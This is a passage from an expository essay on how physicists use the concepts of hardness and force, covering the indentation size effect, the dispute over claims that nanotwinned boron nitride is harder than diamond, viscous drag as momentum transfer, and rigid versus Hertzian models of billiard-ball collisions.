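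ρ(extra) = 3 tan²θ/(2*bh*)

where *h* is the depth. Dislocations obstruct one another, and the stress needed to move them grows with the square root of their total density. If the metal would contain a density ρ(stored) in any case, its hardness *H* exceeds the hardness *H*₀ of a very deep dent by the factor √(1 + ρ(extra)/ρ(stored)). Collecting the constants into a single length *h*\* = 3 tan²θ/(2*b*ρ(stored)) gives

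(*H*/*H*₀)² = 1 + *h*\*/*h*

With copper's atomic step and a cone as steep as a Berkovich pyramid, *h*\* = 1.6 µm corresponds to about 470 km of stored dislocation line per cubic millimetre. A dent 0.1 µm deep adds about 7,500 km per cubic millimetre. The table applies the formula to this soft metal, with *H*₀ = 0.6 GPa, and to an imaginary alloy with *H*₀ = 0.9 GPa and *h*\* = 0.25 µm.

| Depth of dent | *H*/*H*₀ for the soft metal | Hardness of the soft metal | Hardness of the alloy |
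|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 1.08 | 0.65 GPa | 0.91 GPa |
| 1 µm | 1.61 | 0.97 GPa | 1.01 GPa |
| 0.1 µm | 4.12 | 2.47 GPa | 1.68 GPa |

With the same tip, method and samples, the alloy is harder than the soft metal at 10 µm but softer at 0.1 µm.

Experiments on copper wires support the explanation. Hutchinson (2000) reproduces measurements in which fine wires were relatively stronger than thick ones when twisted but showed essentially no such difference when stretched. Twisting strains the outside of a wire more than its centre, and this uneven strain requires extra dislocations, whereas stretching strains the whole cross-section equally and requires none. If the fine wires had been made of stronger copper, they would have been stronger in both tests.

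At 0.1 µm, though, the formula is an extrapolation. That depth is no greater than the radius of a typical tip, so the pyramid acts more like a ball, and computer models that include the rounding give different results from the formula. In a flawless crystal, a very shallow dent may also meet no dislocations. The pressure under the tip in sapphire can climb to about 47 GPa before a few dozen dislocations form in a burst, then drop to about 28 GPa. Sapphire is a form of corundum, whose ordinary Vickers number of 1,860 corresponds to a pressure of about 20 GPa.

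No single one of these values is the true hardness, because different uses call for different values. An engineer who wants the strength of a bar needs *H*₀. Dividing it by Tabor's factor of three gives a yield stress of 0.2 GPa for the soft metal. The same rule applied to the shallowest dent would give 0.82 GPa, and a bar designed to that figure would fail. An engineer with a coating 1 µm thick needs the shallow value, since a 10 µm dent would go through the coating into the material beneath. For shallow dents, "hardness" still refers to the pressure at which the metal flows, but the strength of a bar can no longer be inferred from it. This makes the size effect closer to a Stokes facade than to the quasi-attribute of the previous section.

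### Diamond is a poor yardstick

Researchers who study very hard materials usually give Vickers hardness in GPa, so diamond's 9,000 becomes 88 GPa. But diamond's hardness varies. The American Ceramic Society gives a range of 70 to 150 GPa for its indentation strength, and Xu and Tian (2015), in *Superhard materials*, report about 110 GPa on one face of a natural diamond crystal and about 62 GPa on another. Whether a material at 85 GPa is harder than diamond therefore depends on which of these faces the tester chose.

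Temperature affects hardness even more. Headlines about materials "harder than diamond" refer to room temperature. At 1,400 kelvin (about 1,130 °C), silicon carbide, a common abrasive, is harder than diamond by the Vickers test. It still has a hardness of about 25 GPa, while that of a diamond crystal falls to about 20 GPa.

### The claim for nanotwinned boron nitride

Cubic boron nitride has the same crystal structure as diamond, with boron and nitrogen atoms in place of carbon, and its single crystals reach a hardness of roughly 50 GPa. Materials scientists can harden it by making its crystal grains smaller, because the boundaries between grains obstruct dislocations. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Ultrahard nanotwinned cubic boron nitride*, used a different kind of boundary. They filled the grains with twins, which are slabs averaging about 3.8 nm thick, each with a crystal structure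 that mirrors its neighbour's.

The group compressed onion-like particles of boron nitride at up to 15 GPa and about 1,800 °C. According to Scientific American's *Hard Up*, this produced transparent lumps about 2 mm across, with a measured Vickers hardness of up to 108 GPa, slightly above that of synthetic diamond. Xu and Tian report that the material was also tougher than commercial tungsten carbide and resisted oxidation up to 1,294 °C, nearly 200 °C higher than single crystals of boron nitride do.

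Dubrovinskaia and Dubrovinsky (2013) challenged the claim in *Controversy about ultrahard nanotwinned cBN*, published in Nature, where the claim had also appeared. They saw no proof that the hardness exceeded 85 GPa, the previous maximum for nanostructured boron nitride. They also disputed the finding that the material keeps getting harder as the twins get thinner, and argued that researchers had known for decades that its microstructure and defects harden it in several ways at once. Natalia Dubrovinskaia, a crystallographer at the University of Bayreuth, had a stake in the dispute because her group had reported values around 85 GPa in 2007.

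Tian and his colleagues published a reply, and in 2014 they claimed a much higher value, about 200 GPa, for diamond filled with twins about 5 nm thick. Xu, another member of the group, and Tian defended such measurements at length in 2015.

### What is in dispute about the measurements

Part of the disagreement concerns load. Vickers numbers for very hard materials fall as the load rises and then level off, and both sides regard the plateau value as the one that matters. Dubrovinskaia told Scientific American that the 2013 paper gave hardness values only for loads up to 7 newtons (N), and that the dents made at higher loads had many cracks around them. She thought the true value might be 80 or 85 GPa if the hardness kept falling at higher loads. Her group's 2007 measurements used loads up to 10 N.

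At a load of 7 N, the Vickers formula gives a dent diagonal of 11.0 µm for a hardness of 108 GPa and 12.4 µm for 85 GPa. The diagonals for the two disputed values therefore differ by only 1.4 µm, a few wavelengths of visible light. A heavier load would make a larger dent, but cracks would then blur its corners and relieve some of the stress.

A deeper disagreement concerns the indenter. Dubrovinskaia calls a Vickers test "absolutely meaningless" if the sample is harder than the diamond indenter. Xu and Tian answer that the indenter and the sample fail in different ways. The indenter is under compression, and they cite compressive strengths for diamond of 223 GPa in its weakest direction and about 470 GPa in others. The sample fails in shear, for which they cite far lower strengths of 93 GPa for diamond and 58 GPa for cubic boron nitride. A diamond indenter can therefore permanently dent diamond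 or something harder. They add that much softer materials have permanently marked hard ones, as when rhenium diboride scratched diamond.

This answers the claim that no dent could form. (The rhenium diboride example also undermines Réaumur's criterion, since a scratch on diamond does not prove that the material that made it is harder.) But the Vickers formula also requires the pyramid to keep its shape while it makes the dent. A Vickers hardness of 108 GPa implies a pressure of about 117 GPa over the dent's projected area, well below 223 GPa. A hardness of 200 GPa implies about 216 GPa, which is above the 180 to 190 GPa at which diamond anvils of a similar shape begin to flow. Xu and Tian's argument therefore supports the boron nitride result better than the later and larger claim for diamond.

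A pyramidal indenter that deforms may even strengthen the sample. Simulations of nanotwinned diamond indicate that when the indenter yields a little, it confines the material under it, which suppresses the collapse of bonds that would otherwise cause the sample to fail. The measured hardness would then depend partly on the indenter.

Elastic recovery is also a problem, as it was with the pyramid in rubber. In one published image of nanotwinned diamond, a load of 9.8 N left a dent with diagonals of 9.17 and 8.42 µm, which gives a hardness of about 235 GPa. A Vickers pyramid has to sink about 1.26 µm to make a dent that wide, but the remaining dent was only about 0.2 µm deep, so about five-sixths of the depth had sprung back. A dent in metal keeps its width after unloading, but a dent in a material that recovers this much may not. If the diagonals had shrunk by 23 per cent, a sample with a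 hardness of 120 GPa under load would appear to have a hardness of 200 GPa.

A nanoindenter would avoid this problem by recording the depth under load, but if the sample's hardness is close to diamond's, the tip often breaks before the sample begins to flow.

### What is in dispute about the word

Over the years, claims that a material is harder than diamond have rested on several different properties. Better instruments could show how wide a dent was under load and whether the pyramid tip kept its shape, but that would not settle which property a material must have more of to count as harder.

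| Material and year | Quantity compared | Value claimed | Value for diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated diamond nanorods, 2005 | Bulk modulus | 491 GPa | 442 GPa |
| Wurtzite boron nitride, 2009 | Indentation strength, by simulation | 18 per cent above diamond | – |
| Nanotwinned boron nitride, 2013 | Vickers hardness | 108 GPa | about 100 GPa (synthetic) |
| Nanotwinned diamond, 2014 | Vickers hardness | about 200 GPa | 62–110 GPa (natural) |

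The nanorods came from Dubrovinskaia's own laboratory. Physics World's *Diamonds are not forever* (2005) said they were harder than diamond and that a material's hardness "is measured by its isothermal bulk modulus". Treating bulk modulus as a measure of hardness is another case of property dragging. Bulk modulus is resistance to being squeezed equally from all sides, which leaves no dent or scratch. Materials with a high bulk modulus are often hard, but tungsten and osmium have bulk moduli of 300 GPa or more, not far below diamond's, and are much softer.

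The 2009 headlines about wurtzite boron nitride, a rare form with a different crystal structure, were based on a calculation. Scientific American (2009) reported Dubrovinskaia's view that the result would remain unproven until someone could isolate the material and test it. The American Ceramic Society reports that researchers later did so and found its indentation strength lower than diamond's. The prediction was wrong, but not because of any disagreement about the meaning of "hard".

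Xu and Tian propose a definition that does without indenters. They define hardness microscopically as the combined resistance of a crystal's chemical bonds to indentation, and estimate it for crystals with shared-electron bonds as

HV = 350 *N*^(2/3) *d*^(−2.5) e^(−1.191*f*)

where *N* is the number of bonding electrons per cubic ångström (0.1 nm cubed), *d* is the bond length in ångströms, and *f* runs from zero for evenly shared electrons towards one for ionic bonds. For diamond, with *N* = 0.705, *d* = 1.54 and *f* = 0, it gives about 94 GPa. The constants come from fitting measured Vickers values, so the formula still depends on the indentation tests it might seem to replace. It also leaves out ordinary metals, whose hardness depends heavily on the dislocations they already contain. Xu and Tian acknowledge that no satisfactory general description covers metals, ionic crystals and covalent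 crystals together.

Xu and Tian also quote an opposing recommendation, that values above 120 GPa "should not be called 'hardness'". That limit is at about the point where the diamond indenter stops being harder than the sample. The recommendation would restrict the word to conditions in which a higher number reliably means a more resistant material. Xu and Tian reject it because indentation hardness is by definition the load divided by the area of a permanent dent, so any permanent dent has a hardness. Two people could therefore agree on the load, the width of the dent and the condition of the pyramid, and still disagree about whether 200 GPa was a hardness.

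The open letter *What does 'harder than diamond' mean?* (Brazhkin, Dubrovinskaia and colleagues, 2004) asked researchers to state the type of indenter, the loads and the orientation of the sample, so that such claims could be compared without settling the definition. Someone who did this and accepted 108 GPa for nanotwinned boron nitride would still have to report that it was much harder than one face of a natural diamond and about as hard as another.

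## Force in particles, constrained bodies and fluids

Force is one of Wilson's main cases, although it seems much better defined than hardness, which has never had an agreed definition. Force appears in the best-known equation of mechanics, F = ma, which equates the total force on a body with its mass times its acceleration. But physicists handle forces in several ways in classical mechanics, the physics of everyday bodies that grew out of Newton's laws, and Wilson argues that the word "force" does not stand for the same thing in all of them.

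Newton defined rational mechanics as the exact science of the motions that result from forces and of the forces that motions require (quoted in Brading and Stan, *Philosophical Mechanics in the Age of Reason*). A physicist may therefore start from a known force and calculate the motion, or start from a known motion and calculate the force.

### Particles that obey a force law

The simplest treatment takes matter to consist of point particles, which have mass and position but no size and act on one another across empty space. The eighteenth-century physicist Roger Boscovich proposed it. A force law gives the strength and direction of the force between each pair of particles, and the equation of motion for particle *i* is

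*m*ᵢ d²**x**ᵢ/d*t*² = Σⱼ **F**ᵢⱼ

where **F**ᵢⱼ is the force that particle *j* exerts on it. For the 70 kg astronaut in orbit, Newton's law of gravitation gives a pull of 608 N from her mass, the Earth's mass and the distance between them, before anyone has observed how she moves. Dividing by 70 kg gives an acceleration of 8.69 m/s². A computer can apply that acceleration for a fraction of a second, find her new position, work out the force there, and continue in this way around the whole orbit.

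Poincaré stated the idea in general form in *Science and Hypothesis*, proposing that a body's acceleration depends only on the positions and velocities of that body and its neighbours. According to Ryckman, Wilson complains that philosophers of science too readily assume that all fundamental laws have the form of these particle equations.

### A bead on a wire

The beads on wires that puzzled Wilson as a student are harder to treat in this way, because nobody supplies a law for the force that the wire exerts. The equation of motion is

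*m* d²**x**/d*t*² = **F** + **N**, with *f*(**x**) = 0

Here **F** is gravity plus any other force with a known law, *f*(**x**) = 0 describes the shape of the wire, and **N** is the unknown force the wire exerts on the bead. On a frictionless wire, **N** is perpendicular to the wire and has whatever size keeps the bead on it.

Suppose a 20 g bead starts from rest at one end of a wire bent into a semicircle of radius *R*, with both ends at the top. When the bead is at an angle θ from the lowest point, it has fallen a distance *R* cos θ, so *v*² = 2*gR* cos θ. To follow the curve it needs an inward acceleration of *v*²/*R*, and the wire must also support part of its weight. Therefore

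*N* = *mv*²/*R* + *mg* cos θ = 3*mg* cos θ

At the bottom this is three times the bead's weight, or 0.59 N. The answer is the same for a steel, brass or glass wire, because the calculation uses no property of the wire except its shape.

The assumed motion does not always determine the forces. A rigid 40 kg table that stands on four legs at the corners of a square weighs 392 N. The table would stay at rest if each leg carried 98 N, but also if two diagonally opposite legs carried 196 N each and the other two carried nothing. To choose between these answers, an engineer has to drop the assumption of rigidity and find how far each leg compresses.

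The philosopher John Norton found a more troubling gap by describing a frictionless dome, infinitely curved at its tip, on which a particle at distance *r* from the top accelerates (in suitable units) at √*r*. A particle placed on the top can stay there for ever. But *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 also satisfies the equation from any time *T* onwards, so the particle may start sliding at any moment without a cause. Norton concluded that classical mechanics is not deterministic. Wilson (2007), in *Determinism and the Mystery of the Missing Physics*, replies that classical physics has several distinct foundations, each commonly incomplete. According to the blog post *Wilson on the Missing Physics* (2009), he thinks Norton relied on one fragment of mechanics and mistook a gap in its description for a fact about how bodies behave. No real solid keeps an infinitely sharp curve under load, so predicting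 what happens on a real dome would require treating it as elastic matter.

### Stress inside continuous matter

Engineers usually treat a steel beam or a river as continuous, with matter at every point. Body forces such as gravity then act throughout the interior of any portion of it, and contact forces act across the portion's boundary, which may be an imaginary cut through the middle of the beam. The contact force per unit area, called the traction, **t**, depends on the direction of the cut. In a hanging wire with a weight on its end, the material above a horizontal cut pulls on the material below, but there is no pull across a vertical cut.

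The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy showed in the 1820s that

**t** = σ**n**

where **n** is a unit vector perpendicular to the cut and the stress σ is a three-by-three array of numbers. His argument depends on size. A cube of water 1 mm wide weighs about 0.00001 N, while the atmosphere presses on each face with about 0.1 N. If the cube shrinks to a thousandth of that width, the weight falls by a factor of a billion but the force on each face by only a million. In a small enough piece, then, the contact forces have to balance among themselves, however the material accelerates. They can do this for pieces of every shape only if the traction depends on **n** in this simple way. The equation of motion becomes

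ρ D**v**/D*t* = ∇·σ + ρ**g**

where ρ is the density, D**v**/D*t* is the acceleration of the material as it moves along, and ∇·σ is the net force per unit volume that arises because the stress varies from place to place. In a fluid without viscosity the only stress is the pressure *p*, and ∇·σ reduces to −∇*p*. CCP5's *Outline Notes on Fluid Mechanics* present that version as Newton's second law for a "fluid particle".

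Unlike a point, a fluid particle has an inside and a boundary. Wilson's *Duhem before Breakfast* shows how much trouble this difference causes even for a stretched string. If a tiny piece of the string is a point, it has no left and right sides for the tension to pull on, and equal and opposite pulls would cancel, leaving nothing to move it. If the piece has length, the pulls at its ends can point in slightly different directions. But gravity and acceleration may then vary along the piece, so it presents the same problem as the whole string.

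Nineteenth-century authors escaped by treating a small enough piece as rigid, as Horace Lamb did openly for a chain. They obtained the equation

*T* ∂²*y*/∂*x*² = ρ ∂²*y*/∂*t*²

where *T* is the tension, *y* the sideways displacement, and ρ here the mass per unit length. It is correct for small vibrations, although they had assumed that a perfectly flexible string consists of stiff pieces. The physicist Pierre Duhem and many of his contemporaries concluded that one has to misdescribe matter at small scales in order to apply mechanics to it at all. Wilson answers that researchers in the twentieth century replaced this pretence with better mathematics.

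In *Review of Mark Wilson, Physics Avoidance*, Fraser describes a later example in which engineers estimated the stresses in aeroplane wings by dividing the wing into squares and calculating at the middle of each edge. The method worked as an approximation, but no wing could consist of such squares, because the stresses at their corners would be infinite.

In many cases all three treatments give the same number. Suppose a 1 kg lamp hangs from a steel wire 1 m long with a cross-section of 1 mm². The lamp stays at rest, so the wire pulls up with 9.81 N. The stress in the wire is 9.81 MPa, which over 1 mm² also gives 9.81 N. The wire has stretched by 0.049 mm and has a stiffness of 200,000 N per metre, so its force law gives 9.81 N again. An engineer who moves between the treatments has no reason here to ask whether "force" has changed meaning.

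### Drag in a gas

When neighbouring layers of a fluid move at different speeds, the faster layer drags the slower one along. If the speed *u* increases with height *y*, the drag per unit area is

τ = μ d*u*/d*y*

where μ is the viscosity. In the equation of motion for fluids, τ is part of the stress, and physicists add it to gravity and pressure as one more force on the fluid particle. The Contact Patch, a website on the physics of vehicles, follows the usual procedure: write down each force on a small box of fluid, add them up, and apply Newton's second law.

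According to De Benedetto, Wilson argues that "force" has a different meaning for a fluid particle, where it denotes the net momentum the particle gains or loses as molecules enter and leave it. The University of Virginia's *Viscosity I* likewise describes viscosity as a measure of how fast momentum passes from a faster stream to a slower one.

Two barges drift side by side without touching, one at 3 m/s and the other at 2 m/s. Every second, each crew tosses a 20 kg sack straight across to the other barge. The slower barge gains 60 kg m/s of momentum with each sack that arrives and loses 40 kg m/s with each that leaves. Its momentum therefore rises by 20 kg m/s every second, just as it would if someone were pushing it with a force of 20 N.

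Molecules do the same in a gas. Let there be *n* molecules per cubic metre, each with mass *m* and average speed v̄, and let λ be the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. In a rough picture, a sixth of the molecules are moving straight up and a sixth straight down, so *n*v̄/6 of them cross each square metre of a horizontal surface every second in each direction. Those from above last collided about a distance λ higher up, and carry the horizontal momentum typical of that height. Those from below carry the momentum typical of a distance λ lower down. The net momentum that passes downward is

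τ ≈ (*n*v̄/6) × *m* × [*u*(*y* + λ) − *u*(*y* − λ)] ≈ ⅓*nm*v̄λ d*u*/d*y*

Since *nm* is the density ρ, comparison with the definition of viscosity gives

μ ≈ ⅓ρv̄λ

For air at 20 °C and sea-level pressure, ρ is 1.20 kg/m³ and v̄ is about 463 m/s. Estimating λ requires the size of a molecule. The density of liquid nitrogen implies that each molecule takes up a cube about 0.39 nm wide, and spheres of that diameter, spaced as in air, would travel about 60 nm between collisions. The formula then gives a viscosity of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, about 40 per cent below the measured value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A full calculation, which allows for the range of molecular speeds and for the momentum that molecules keep after a collision, replaces ⅓ with about ½ and gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

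James Clerk Maxwell's 1859 collision rate for air can't be used to find λ for this test, because he calculated it by applying the same formula to a measured viscosity. The Contact Patch gives the rate as 8 billion collisions a second for each molecule, which at 463 m/s makes λ 58 nm. Putting that λ into the formula would only return the viscosity he started with.

Maxwell also noticed that halving the density of a gas doubles the mean free path λ. The two changes cancel, so the viscosity should stay the same. He doubted this at first, but his own experiments in the 1860s confirmed it over a wide range of pressures. His formula for viscosity also implies that hot gases are more viscous, because their molecules move faster. The viscosity of air does rise by about a fifth between 20 and 100 °C.

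Over the same range, the viscosity of water falls by more than two-thirds. Molecules in a liquid are too crowded to fly freely between layers, so they transfer momentum mainly through the forces between neighbours. Wilson's description therefore fits gases much better than liquids. Even the narrower phrase "viscous force" covers two mechanisms, which respond to heat in opposite ways.

### Force as an uneven facade

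For friction between solids, De Benedetto summarises Wilson's view that "force" refers instead to a net effect of the strength of the underlying material. Rough metal surfaces touch only at their high points, which weld together under pressure and must shear before the surfaces can slide. The pressure on these points is about three times the yield stress, as in a hardness test, so a steel block that presses down with 100 N may touch the surface below over only 0.05 mm². The friction is roughly this area multiplied by the stress needed to shear the welds.

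| What physicists call a force | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Gravity on a satellite | A pull exerted from a distance |
| A wire's force on a bead | The push of a very slightly bent wire |
| Tension inside a steel rod | Pulls between atoms on opposite sides of a cut |
| Friction between metal blocks | Resistance of small welds to shearing |
| Viscous drag in air | Momentum carried across by molecules |

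These differences make "force" the standard example of an uneven facade, though it is less fragmented than "hardness". In De Benedetto's formal reconstruction of the viscous case, directly connected patches have to agree on at least some applications. The lamp is one example of such agreement.

Some entries in the table support Wilson better than others. The bead differs from the satellite mainly in how one finds the force, since the wire does push on the bead, and someone who knew the wire's stiffness could calculate the push from a law. Viscous drag in air is a much better case, because the number that enters F = ma there does not measure a push or pull between the two layers.

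Physicists came to use "force" this way through property dragging. In the nineteenth century, they extended Newton's mechanics to larger and messier systems and found that they could describe fluids with mathematics very similar to that for other bodies, which Wilson calls a computational opportunity. They could then present the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids as a special case of Newton's second law, although "force" now referred to a different property.

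### Hertz's complaint

The German physicist Heinrich Hertz noticed a problem with "force" long before Wilson did. In *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894), he wrote that physicists had gathered "more relations than can be completely reconciled among themselves" around the terms "force" and "electricity".

Hertz gives the example of a stone whirled on a string. If a 0.5 kg stone moves at 4 m/s in a circle of radius 1 m, the string pulls it inward with 8 N. Teachers often say that an outward centrifugal force of 8 N balances this pull, but by Newton's first law, the stone would move in a straight line if the forces on it balanced. Hertz asked whether the centrifugal force was anything more than the stone's inertia, which F = ma already includes in the term ma. Wilson similarly remarks that authors writing about the string often count mass times acceleration as one of the body forces, though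 strictly it is not a force.

The same problem affects "body". Kitcher (2024), in a review of Wilson's *Imitation of Rigor* (2022), sets out Hertz's dilemma. If the bodies in Newton's first law have size, it is unclear which point's velocity the law refers to. If they are points, it is unclear how the law applies to real objects. Brading and Stan trace a related problem through the eighteenth century, when philosophers and mathematicians had surprising difficulty finding a single concept of body that would suit a theory of matter, explain motion and serve mechanics.

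Hertz thought the remedy was to rebuild mechanics from a clear set of axioms. In *Imitation of Rigor*, Wilson praises Hertz's diagnosis but rejects this remedy, which he thinks led later philosophers to treat every conceptual problem as a lack of axioms. The conflicting rules for "force" had accumulated because each solved a certain type of problem. An axiom system that kept only rules consistent with each other would lose some of those solutions. Working physicists instead keep the rules and control how results pass between them, often by assigning them to different scales, until the parts "no longer grind against one another inconsistently".

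Kitcher would state the problem more broadly, because he thinks it can arise wherever people use a concept successfully in different contexts, whether or not those contexts differ in scale. Fraser defends axioms as a tool for particular jobs. Wilson's examples count against the idea that axioms can organise all of science, but an abstract framework helped physicists introduce the electromagnetic field, for which intuitive mechanical pictures were a poor guide.

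### What F = ma leaves out

The physicist Frank Wilczek had the same trouble as Wilson when he was a student. In *Whence the Force of F = ma?*, Wilczek (2004) recalls that he expected an algorithm from classical mechanics and found "a sort of culture" instead. He argues that mass and acceleration have meanings independent of the equation, but force does not. F = ma therefore predicts nothing without further assumptions about which forces occur.

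Many of these assumptions go unstated. Students learn to assume that mass is conserved, that forces do not depend on velocity, that every force has an equal and opposite partner, and that the force between two bodies points along the line joining them. The second and third assumptions fail for magnetic forces between charged particles, and the fourth fails for molecular forces. Students pick up more assumptions when they reach friction and constraints. In the last article of the series, Wilczek (2005) compares F = ma to a language that makes it easy to express facts about the world. He adds that one can translate the rules for acceleration, but not those for force, into a computer program without serious loss.

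This comes close to Wilson's position, and Wilczek's explanation of why the language works resembles variable reduction. Ordinary matter settles into a stable internal state, and disturbing most of its parts takes a lot of energy, so a few quantities can describe it. But Wilczek is more hopeful about fundamental physics. He thinks the equations of modern particle physics leave much less to interpretation, although in practice nobody can solve them very well.

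### Are all forces really forces between particles?

A defender of the classical picture can reply that this variety is superficial. On this view, matter consists of particles that exert forces on one another, and the other "forces" are convenient summaries of the forces between particles.

The reply explains how the wire's force always matches the bead's speed. The bead presses on the wire with 0.59 N at the lowest point. If the wire resists with a million newtons per metre, it gives way by about 0.6 micrometres, and the repulsion between its atoms and those of the bead supplies the required force. A faster bead presses in further and meets a larger force. The reply also shows that the constraint method will fail when the wire bends too far to keep its shape. Stress in a steel rod is similarly the sum of the forces between atoms on either side of a cut.

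But the simplest version of the reply gives wrong answers for solids. If particles attract and repel only in pairs, along the lines between them, then when a rod of a simple material that is alike in all directions is stretched, the fractional decrease in its width should be a quarter of the fractional increase in its length. The measured ratio is about 0.29 for steel, nearly 0.5 for rubber and close to zero for cork. The theory gives such a material one elastic constant, but two are needed to fit the experiments. Wilson notes that Duhem dismissed Boscovich's approach as empirically unsound for this reason. A modern defender can add forces that depend on angles or on several atoms at once, but these come from the quantum behaviour of electrons, and Wilczek points out that force does not appear in the basic equation of quantum mechanics. An engineer also cannot tell from the pairwise laws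 what to calculate for a large object. Coopersmith (2015) observes that even a rigid rotating body needs a formula that depends on its shape, and that a body that bends or stretches needs an energy density at every point.

In a gas the reduction succeeds, and it supports Wilson, because the particle account fully explains the drag between a faster and a slower layer without treating it as a sum of forces between their particles. Physicists calculate stress from particles by adding the forces between particles on opposite sides of a surface to the momentum of the particles that cross it. In ordinary air the forces account for less than one per cent of the total. The slower layer speeds up because molecules from the faster layer replace some of its own. The arriving molecules exert forces when they collide with others in the slower layer, but these forces cancel in pairs and so cannot change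 the layer's total momentum.

Besides the force laws, the calculation also assumes that molecules collide often enough to take on the average motion around them over distances much shorter than those over which the flow changes. At a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, the mean free path λ in air is about 6 mm. Between plates 1 mm apart, most molecules fly straight from one plate to the other, and the drag depends on the pressure. One can still add up the collisions, but the gas no longer has a viscosity that relates the drag to the local change in speed.

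Wilczek describes force, roughly, as the rate of change of momentum. Defining force as any transfer of momentum is consistent and covers gravity, wires and gases, but it classes too much as force. Wind blowing through an open window carries momentum into the room, and in the equation for fluids this transfer is grouped with the acceleration of the air. Only the part carried by random molecular motion counts as stress.

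Whether a transfer of momentum in a fluid counts as a force or as movement of the fluid depends on the scale of the description. Weather forecasters cannot follow every gust, so they use average wind speeds over large areas and count the momentum carried by gusts as a stress. Ten metres above a field in a moderate breeze, this stress is about 0.1 pascals, while the viscous stress from molecular motion is about a millionth of a pascal. A model detailed enough to follow the gusts would treat the momentum they carry as part of the air's movement and would not include a separate stress for them.

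## What happens when billiard balls collide

A physicist who wants more detail about a collision between two billiard balls has to change descriptions several times, even though the problem looks like one of the simplest in mechanics. Wilson (2006) uses such cases in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Formalism* to argue that it is hard to set out the whole of classical mechanics on a self-contained basis.

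Suppose a pool ball with a diameter of 57 mm and a mass of 0.156 kg slides without spinning at 2 m/s and hits an identical stationary ball head-on.

### Rigid balls

The simplest treatment assumes that both balls keep their shape. The collision conserves momentum, so the two speeds afterwards must add up to 2 m/s. The other equation uses the coefficient of restitution *e*, which is the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they approached:

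*v*₁ + *v*₂ = 2 m/s

*v*₂ − *v*₁ = *e* × 2 m/s

If *e* is 0.95, the first ball continues at 0.05 m/s and the second leaves at 1.95 m/s. The balls lose 4.9 per cent of their kinetic energy. Someone has to measure *e*, because the treatment gives no way to calculate it. Engineering handbooks give about 0.94 for glass, 0.81 to 0.89 for ivory and 0.15 to 0.20 for lead.

Rigid balls cannot flatten, so their speeds must change instantly, which would take an infinite force. Physicists avoid this problem by working with the impulse, the total effect of the force over the time it acts. Here the impulse is 0.156 × 1.95, or 0.304 newton-seconds (N s).

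Physicists have not always drawn the same conclusions from calling a body "rigid." In the 2024 book review *Katherine Brading and Marius Stan's Philosophical Mechanics in the Age of Reason*, Wilson recalls that Newton expected two perfectly hard particles to stop when they collided, because they had no internal means of regaining their shape. In a modern textbook, rigid balls can rebound with any coefficient of restitution *e* up to 1.

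With three balls, the treatment does not give a definite answer. If the moving ball hits two stationary balls that already touch each other, and no energy is lost, the last ball might leave at 2 m/s while the other two end up at rest. Or the first ball might bounce back at 0.67 m/s while the other two move forward together at 1.33 m/s. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy.

### Balls that flatten and spring back

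To find the force, a physicist has to let the balls deform. Heinrich Hertz, who later complained about the confusion around "force", worked out how in 1882. When two balls press together, they flatten over a small round spot. If their centres move closer by a distance δ, the radius of the spot grows in proportion to √δ. The pressure is proportional to δ divided by that radius, and the area to the radius squared, so the force is proportional to δ times the radius, or δ^(3/2). For two identical balls,

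*F* = *K*δ^(3/2), where *K* = *E*√*D* / (3(1 − ν²))

Here *D* is the diameter, *E* is Young's modulus, and ν is the fraction by which the material narrows when stretched, divided by the fraction by which it lengthens. With *E* = 6 GPa and ν = 0.35, reasonable values for a hard resin, *K* is about 5.4 × 10⁸ in SI units.

At the moment of greatest compression both balls move at 1 m/s, and half of the original 0.312 joules is stored in the flattened material. Hertz's law gives the stored energy as (2/5)*K*δ^(5/2). Setting this equal to 0.156 joules makes δ about 0.22 mm and the force about 1,770 N, more than a thousand times the weight of a ball. The contact lasts about 2.94δ/*v*, or 0.32 milliseconds, where *v* is the speed of approach.

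| Question | Rigid balls with *e* = 0.95 | Elastic balls with Hertz's law |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds afterwards | 0.05 and 1.95 m/s | 0 and 2 m/s |
| Energy lost | 4.9 per cent | None |
| Impulse | 0.304 N s | 0.312 N s |
| Greatest force | Infinite | 1,770 N |
| Duration of contact | Zero | 0.32 milliseconds |
| Width of contact | A single point | 3.5 mm |

Hertz's law also solves the three-ball problem. The last ball leaves with nearly all the speed, while the first moves slowly backwards and the middle one slowly forwards.

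However, the more detailed treatment predicts a perfect rebound for any material, even lead, so the rigid-ball model with a measured *e* is better for finding the final speeds. It also still assumes some rigidity. Hertz calculated the flattening as if the balls were pressed together slowly, and the calculation treats the rest of each ball as moving all at once. "Rigid" now describes each ball except the region near the contact, and "force" means the sum of the pressures over the contact spot.

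### Waves inside the balls

When a real ball is struck, the impact starts a compression wave, which travels through this resin at about 2,450 m/s and takes 23 microseconds to reach the far side. The far side does not move until the wave arrives, whereas in Hertz's treatment it begins to change speed at the first touch.

Michael Liston's review of *Physics Avoidance* describes the same kind of contradiction in the buckling of a loaded column. The load must wiggle to send a pulse down the column, but the usual calculation assumes fixed ends, so the load "wiggles and does not wiggle". Physicists normally avoid such contradictions by keeping to one timescale. When pool balls collide, a wave can cross a ball and return about seven times during the contact, which leaves time for the stresses to even out. Hertz's assumption that the balls press together slowly therefore works well, although it is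 false at every instant.

Treating the coefficient of restitution as a property of the material works badly for rods. When a 10 cm resin rod travelling at 2 m/s strikes the end of a stationary 20 cm rod of the same thickness, a compression wave runs along the short rod, returns as a wave that relieves the pressure, and leaves that rod at rest. The long rod moves off at an average of 1 m/s, still vibrating. Half the original energy is in its overall motion and half is in the vibration. The coefficient of restitution is 0.5, even though both rods are perfectly elastic and neither has warmed up or been damaged. The coefficient therefore depends on the shapes of the bodies as well as the material, and handbook figures hold only for bodies like those tested.

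According to Wilson, another reason people play pool with balls and not rectangular slugs is that a ball's curved rear wall focuses the returning waves, which help push the other ball away. He gives no figure for this effect, and Hertz's law predicts a full rebound without following the waves, so it is hard to tell how much focusing adds. He also reports that the numerical methods and computers needed to simulate the waves arrived only well into the twentieth century. David Hume listed "communication of motion by impulse" among the ultimate causes that people could ever discover, and Wilson wonders whether Hume would have been so dismissive about underlying causes if he had seen such a simulation.

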